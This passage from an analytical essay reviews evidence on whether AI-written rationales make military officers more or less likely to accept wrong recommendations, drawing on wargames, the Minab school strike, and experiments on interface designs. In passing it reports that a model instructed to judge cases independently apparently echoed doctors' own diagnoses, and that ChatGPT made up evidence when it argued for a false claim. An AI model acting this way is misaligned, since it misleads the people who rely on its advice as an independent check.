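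Wargames offer more direct evidence, because officers in them have worked with plans that a language model wrote. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the U.S. Army War College. In July 2025, a team of officers on a staff course used Donovan, a system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network, to help design a campaign in the Pacific. Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but did not account for resource limits.

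About thirty minutes into play, the team realized the plan wouldn't work. One member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the episode delayed the necessary changes and nearly cost the team the game.

They present this as a case of automation bias, and for that one officer it probably was. But the rest of the team did find the flaw, half an hour late, and recovered from the error. A team without Donovan might also have overlooked its resource limits, and a single game can't show whether the machine made that more likely.

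In the other exercise, Army strategists in training drew up a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they didn't simply adopt it. But they never considered Taiwan, and the machine's output didn't mention it either, nor did the material the machine was given. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason about situations without precedent, but an afternoon with GPT-4o is thin evidence for such a broad claim. A safer conclusion is that a team can't count on an aid to bring up something all its members have overlooked.

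Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They describe what happened in the games but don't report how many right and wrong recommendations the officers accepted, with and without reasons. Surveys don't provide those counts either. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Lushenko and Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its proper use. An officer who expresses conservative views in a survey may behave differently when losing a game.

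### What changes in a headquarters

Several conditions of command could make written reasons more dangerous or less, and the existing evidence covers some better than others.

Time pressure has a measurable effect, though a small one in the aircraft task. In the nine-country experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, which combined a shorter time limit with a hidden feature. Seven seconds is too short to read a paragraph, so in air defense a rationale would mostly go unread. Campaign planning takes days, so staff can check the reasons. The risk may be greatest in between, when an officer has ten minutes, which is enough time to read a page of argument but not to send out a drone to check it.

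Experience should help officers who know the subject resist a bare AI verdict, but it may help less when the verdict comes with a good argument. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, where the verdicts came without arguments, people with perfect practice scores switched after 18% of them, compared with more than 25% for people who had got every practice picture wrong. When arguments were given, Khanna and colleagues found that the students harmed on balance by reasons were the capable, appropriately unsure ones, and Lane and colleagues found little difference between experts and volunteers.

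Experience can also teach people to let the machine decide. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air defense system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. An operator in such a unit follows custom when he accepts the machine's label, while a cadet alone at a laptop has no such custom to follow.

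Commanders in a headquarters also work with other people, which none of the experiments with individuals could reproduce. In the Pacific wargame, colleagues had to overrule the officer who deferred to Donovan. A rival opinion gives a commander something to compare with the machine's recommendation, and it helps most when it was formed independently. If the intelligence and planning sections have both asked the same model, their agreement adds little evidence, as was the case when the Vietnam advisors agreed with the hamlet chiefs they had talked to.

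The last condition is that a commander has to answer for the result. The cadets had almost nothing at stake, since they earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for finishing the survey, however they answered. An officer who might face an inquiry has a strong motive to check a recommendation, but also a motive to have one he can point to afterward. Dobos and colleagues describe military ethicists' worry that people will lean on a machine because it lets them share the blame. A rationale would serve that purpose better than a number, because the officer could say he had reviewed the system's reasons, even if the review took twenty seconds.

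Officers' willingness to follow advice may also depend on what it recommends. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. If officers expect to be judged that way, they will be warier of advice to strike than of advice to wait. They would then be less likely to resist an aid that wrongly recommends waiting, however good or bad its reasons.

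Sometimes commanders well above the officer at the screen make the decision to accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to judge each target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders accept low confidence, an operator who follows the rules will pass on many wrong names without any automation bias, and how well the reasons on his screen are written will make little difference.

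### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from the 157 reported by a United Nations mission to at least 175, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign.

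The first accounts blamed people. In March, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said much the same. Reviewers who had only outdated information and didn't compare old and new satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

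Accounts in September added AI to the causes. A Chinese summary of the American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the most detail. American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly colored walls and a soccer field visible by 2018. Some American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the missed record as a note saying the site was a school.

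It may be too strong to call this an ignored warning, because the people who chose the targets may never have seen the record.

The same officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

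Headlines have gone further than this. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, but its summary of the Bloomberg report lists heavy use of Maven as one contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence and old images. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Only the Pentagon's own inquiry could settle whether it did, and the Pentagon had not published that inquiry by October 23, when the EconoTimes article appeared.

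Lawfare reports speculation that Claude Gov, Anthropic's generative AI for defense work, was partly to blame. The speculation arose because the strike came days after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

Lawfare itself argues that the use of AI is irrelevant because the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed with or without it. The database error supports this, since a major with a paper file that listed the site as military could have made the same mistake. But the reported expectation that Maven would catch such errors is a failure that depends on the software, because nobody expects a paper file to flag them.

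On that account, the failure was closer to an error of omission than one of commission, because staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. Written reasons could have helped only by showing what nobody had checked. For example, a line giving the date of the site's last review might have prompted someone to look at a newer photograph. A fluent sentence based on the same database, calling the site an established military facility, would have repeated the error and made it sound more certain. Neither could have mentioned the analysts' record from 2019 if the software had no access to it.

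The public accounts don't establish whether Maven displayed any written reasons for this target, or whether anybody read them.

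## Ways of presenting machine advice that help readers reject errors

Developers could make a small change, such as adding the date of a target's last review, or a larger one, such as having the model generate arguments against its own recommendation or hiding the recommendation until the reader has written down an answer. Researchers have tried several of these larger changes on students, doctors and paid volunteers. Designs that lead people to reject more wrong advice often also lead them to reject more correct advice or slow them down, so a headquarters needs to know how large each effect is likely to be.

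### Reasons for and against

A two-sided rationale gives written reasons both for and against the machine's recommendation. For Site B, the reason to cross would be that two drone passes showed few defenders, and the reasons not to would be that the newer pass is nine hours old and that the image-recognition software gave a probability of only 0.62. A tired officer could then read the objections instead of having to think of them.

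Palod and colleagues compared two-sided rationales with other ways of showing a model's answer. They recruited high school graduates, 25 for each of five groups, and gave each person eight problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants probably couldn't solve the problems, but they knew enough science to follow an argument about them. Half the model's answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they judged an answer correctly.

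The results include precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

acceptance of wrong answers = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

When people saw only the answer, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so they accepted about 53% of the wrong answers. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other groups. The rates that Palod and colleagues report directly differ from these by up to 1.5 percentage points.

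| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 |
| One-sided rationale | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Two-sided rationale | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

People who saw two-sided rationales accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer. The paper's abstract calls traces and one-sided rationales "persuasive but not informative," which is too harsh on both. One-sided rationales raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by five, so they helped people somewhat to tell the two apart. People who read full traces told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read two-sided rationales, but they were more likely to accept answers of either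 kind.

These differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided rationales could be due to chance.

If the gap is real, its value depends on how often the aid is right. The two-sided rationale lowered acceptance of right answers by 7 points and of wrong answers by 11, compared with a one-sided rationale. That is clearly worthwhile if the aid is right half the time, as it was in this experiment. If the aid is right 90 times in 100, readers would reject about six more right recommendations for each additional wrong one they reject. A commander might accept that trade-off for a strike but not for a supply route.

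Two-sided rationales helped most when people thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time. On those problems, people who saw a two-sided rationale judged 64% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for people who saw only the answer. When people said they knew the solution immediately, they did worse with a two-sided rationale (62%) than with the answer alone (80%). Such cases were presumably few, since Palod and colleagues had chosen people who weren't supposed to know the answers. Still, an engineer who knows the riverbank might do better without a list of objections.

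Readers may not choose the design that serves them best. They rated one-sided rationales as helpful 83% of the time and two-sided ones 72% of the time. A headquarters that picks an aid by asking officers which display they like could easily end up with the one that led readers to accept wrong answers most often.

The idea of showing readers explanations for and against a claim goes back at least to Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people, 16 in each group, to check tricky claims based on Wikipedia, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. Some people saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Others saw no verdict, but two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

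When the single explanation was wrong, people who read it judged 35% of the claims correctly, compared with 56% for people who read both sides. When the single explanation was right, people who read both sides did worse, at 73% compared with 87%. ChatGPT's single explanations were right for 78% of the claims, so presenting both sides lowered overall accuracy by about six points. Some of the difference may come from hiding the verdict, since the experiment presented both sides and hid the verdict at the same time.

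Many readers chose the side with the stronger argument. In about a quarter of the explanations for their choices, readers said that both sides had reached the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one. That was a useful clue, but it depended on ChatGPT's failure. When ChatGPT did argue for a false claim, it sometimes made up the evidence. For example, it repeated a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins as though Wikipedia confirmed it, when he ranked fifth. A newer model can probably write a plausible case against almost any sound plan, and a staff would have to check that case too.

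### Answering before the advice appears

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, makes readers think before they see the recommendation. The best-known test with machine advice is *To Trust or to Think*, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and gave reasons for the replacements it suggested.

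Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately. Others used one of three "forcing" designs, which made them answer first, click a button to see the advice or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if its advice appeared immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The 48% combines all three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

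Forcing also helped people recover from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it. But people who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so even with forcing, wrong advice left people worse off than no advice.

Across all the questions, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without. Forcing helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so it must have lowered accuracy on the rest, from about 72% to about 67% judging by the averages.

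People tended to trust and like a design less when they handled wrong advice better with it. Forcing also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. A watch officer may be less willing to think hard at the end of a shift, and so benefit less.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles of language models in decisions, cites research suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias. In that research, people wrote their own answer, read the source document or highlighted text before judging a model's output.

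Most of these participants worked outside their own profession, which may be the largest difference from a headquarters. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 American doctors on difficult diagnoses with a customized GPT-4. Some doctors saw the model's opinion first, while others wrote their own diagnosis first. The first group averaged 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be chance. Doctors scored about 75% without the model. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored nearly nine points higher.

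This is weak evidence against answering first as a way to catch errors. The model alone scored close to 90%, so anything that makes people keep their own answers is likely to lower their scores.

The trial also found a problem with having doctors answer before they consulted the model. These doctors pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering their answers, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model hadn't seen a doctor's answer. A doctor who saw his own three diagnoses in the model's list might reasonably have mistaken them for an independent second opinion.

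Readers who stick to their first answer can reject good advice as well as errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed images of ears before seeing advice from image-recognition software, and disagreed with it 499 times. They accepted the software's diagnosis in 395 of those cases, and it was wrong in 16. They rejected it in the other 104, which caught 33 of its errors but may have cost them as many as 71 correct diagnoses. Answering first lets readers compare the advice with their own judgment, but it can also make them defend that judgment.

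### Questions about a plan

A reader can also answer questions about a machine's plan after seeing it. Reviewing a plan is closer to a staff's work than checking a single answer, because a staff examines a whole course of action. In Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed plans that GPT-4o had written for jobs such as summarizing product reviews, and the drafts that followed from those plans. Three of the five plans had a planted error, such as a missing step.

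Before giving their final judgment, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind one step of the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who asked "what if?" missed the most. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who only clicked a button. The abstract's statement that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only as a ranking of the groups.

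In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences among participants and tasks, looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate judgment by more than half compared with the control group. People also judged the flawed plans more accurately than the sound ones. Both findings are the opposite of the raw results, and the most likely explanation may be that the researchers coded the outcome backward in that analysis.

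Participants in separate interviews found the what-if question more helpful, although it was associated with the worst results. Military staffs also rely heavily on what-if questions when they test a plan against possible enemy actions. They spend hours on this, with people playing the enemy, so results from an online form with two questions provide little evidence about whether the military practice works.

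### Warnings, marked words and withheld answers

The simplest design is a warning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning and two more elaborate designs on 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o with a short explanation and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

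One group saw the advice with a one-sentence reminder to verify it. For another group, the researchers colored the words the model had generated with the least confidence. A third group saw an argument for the model's answer but had to infer the answer themselves. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
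|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with reasons | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words marked | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Marking words and withholding the answer also seem to have reduced acceptance of correct advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the warning was associated with better results on both kinds of advice, and it added almost no reading time.

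It is surprising that a one-sentence reminder to verify did so well, particularly as participants weren't supposed to look anything up. If the effect is real, the reminder must have worked by making people reread the question. But the improvement was barely statistically significant, and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number. None of the designs clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad on the jars.

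Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. In a headquarters, staff might stop noticing a sentence at the bottom of every recommendation within a few days. A note can also increase reliance on advice. West Point cadets followed an adviser more often because one sentence described it as extensively tested.

Colors that mark uncertain words are easy to misread, though they seem more precise than a general warning. Bo and colleagues marked a word in pink if the model had given it a probability below about 61%, and in red if below about 37%. These probabilities measure how likely the model was to choose that word, not how likely the claim is to be true. In the Site B paragraph, "lightly" might turn red because the model could just as well have written "thinly," while "confirms" stayed unmarked. An officer would then worry about the wrong word. On the LSAT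 questions, people who saw the marked text gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they were right to do so.

Withholding the answer took the most time. In the jar task, people had to finish the model's calculation to get its estimate, and many apparently didn't. The share who moved at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw it in full. Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing any advice, so these results show how the designs affect people who have already thought about the question. People who go straight to the machine's answer might respond differently.

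### Showing reasons only when the model is confident

If explanations make both right and wrong advice more persuasive, a developer could try to attach them mainly to right advice. For future work, Si and colleagues suggested an aid that shows its explanation when the explanation is likely to be right and otherwise shows only the source passages.

The officer in the earlier hypothetical example shows what this might achieve. When he sees only a number, he accepts 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. Seeing reasons as well raises those rates to 90% and 58%. Suppose the aid is right 90 times in 100 and shows reasons only when its confidence is high, which happens for 80 of the right recommendations and four of the wrong ones.

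| When reasons appear | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 72 | 4.0 |
| Always | 81 | 5.8 |
| When confidence is high | 80 | 4.7 |
| At random, equally often | 79.6 | 5.5 |

A commander who sees the aid's reasons only when it is confident keeps nearly all the benefit of reasons and avoids more than half of the harm. But this depends on the aid being confident less often when it is wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, showing reasons selectively is no better than showing them at random.

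Confidence figures can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding when to show an aid's reasons. An aid that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90%" to every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But because the figure never changes, a rule based on it would show reasons either every time or never. Selective display requires figures that are higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones, on the kind of decision the staff is making.

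Language models don't reliably give accurate confidence figures when asked. Palod and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues showing that models often overstate their confidence, particularly on questions that need specialist knowledge. A developer could instead compare the model's confidence with how often its past recommendations were right. This is feasible for fuel estimates, because someone eventually measures the fuel. For predictions of what an enemy will do, there may be only a few dozen comparable cases, and the enemy may have changed its habits since.

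Officers would also learn that reasons appeared only when the aid was confident, and would then probably treat a paragraph of reasons as an endorsement of the recommendation. If that made the officer in the example accept 90% of the confident errors, he would accept six wrong recommendations in total, slightly more than if he always saw reasons. He might make up for this by becoming warier when reasons were missing.

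When the aid's confidence is low, it could show its probability and the original reports without an argument. That would avoid combining probabilities with reasons, which hurt the medical students in Wuhan. Probabilities had made the students more cautious, but adding reasons weakened that effect.

### The commander's estimate and the original reports

A headquarters can change its own procedures without waiting for a developer. The commander can write down his own estimate before he opens the aid's recommendation, which is the closest equivalent to answering first. A sentence such as "Site C, unless the bridging equipment can't get there by dawn" would be enough to compare with the recommendation, and would also record what would change his mind.

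Experiments have tested this only with individuals, and the mixed results with doctors and volunteers give little reason for confidence that it would help a commander. It also fits awkwardly with how staffs plan. In the U.S. Army, the commander gives planning guidance before the staff develops courses of action, and an officer might naturally paste that guidance into the aid. The aid might then echo the commander's preferences, as the model seems to have echoed the doctors' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The aid needs the commander's objective, but not his preferred crossing.

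*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* recommends a similar safeguard for clinics, in which the doctor and the model each record a judgment before either is shown the other's. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis.

Links to the original reports have stronger evidence behind them. Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers. In a study by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia passages without an explanation from ChatGPT correctly judged 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 35% for people who read its explanation. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, and reading the explanation took one.

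Showing people both the passages and the explanation didn't combine their advantages. They judged 43% of those claims correctly and took 2.7 minutes. With 16 people in each group, the drop from 54% with the passages alone could be chance, but there was no sign that the explanation helped. A staff that has time to read the reports should perhaps read them before the rationale.

Links show only what the search found. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the search retrieved everything needed to check a claim in about four out of five cases, and people did worse when something was missing. In the Minab case, links to the main database would have led only to the old entry. A list of the databases the aid did not search might have been more useful.

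### A second reader

Another common staff practice is to have someone else review the recommendation. Suppose the officer who accepts 90% of right recommendations and 58% of wrong ones passes those he accepts to a colleague who reads the same rationale and has the same acceptance rates. If their judgments were independent, both would accept only 34% of the wrong recommendations, but they would also accept only 81% of the right ones.

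In practice the two officers' judgments wouldn't be independent, because a paragraph that misled the first is likely to mislead the second. They would probably both accept between 34% and 58% of wrong recommendations. A reviewer who sees the recommendation and the original reports, but not the rationale, is less likely to repeat the mistake. The reviewer should also use a different model or none.

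The evidence for assigning a separate reviewer is mostly indirect. In the Pacific wargame, other members of the team overruled the officer who trusted the machine's plan, but nobody had assigned them to review it. The experiments on machine advice tested people deciding alone, so using a separate reviewer remains a recommendation. It also requires a spare officer, and a headquarters that has cut its staff because of AI may not have one.

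### Separating evidence from judgment

Paragraphs like the one about Site B already violate Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for written analysis at American intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. It also defines standard terms for probabilities, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "roughly even chance" for 45% to 55%.

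An aid that followed the directive might present the crossing like this, in another invented example:

> Evidence: The images come from two drone passes over Site B, the newer nine hours old. Image-recognition software gave a probability of 0.62 that the site was lightly held.
>
> Assumption: If the site was lightly held then, there is a one-in-four chance that the enemy has since reinforced it.
>
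> Judgment: There is a roughly even chance that the site is still lightly held.
>
> Not known: Where the enemy's reserve is, and whether he expects a crossing.

The commander can now see that the recommendation depends on an old sighting and a guess about reinforcements. The word "confirms" is gone, and so is the story about the rail bridge, because there was no report to list under "Evidence." An officer who thinks one in four is too low can change it and work out how that affects the recommendation.

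A language model can put an invented troop movement under an "Evidence" heading as easily as in a paragraph. A safer aid would copy the evidence directly from the log, with the time and source of each entry, and have the model write only the judgment. The staff would still have to check whether the log entries were correct.

ICD 203 is a rule for human analysts, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether its layout helps readers reject a language model's errors. A fairly simple test would be to give officers the same right and wrong recommendations, some as ordinary paragraphs and some under the directive's headings, and count how many right and wrong ones they accepted in each format.
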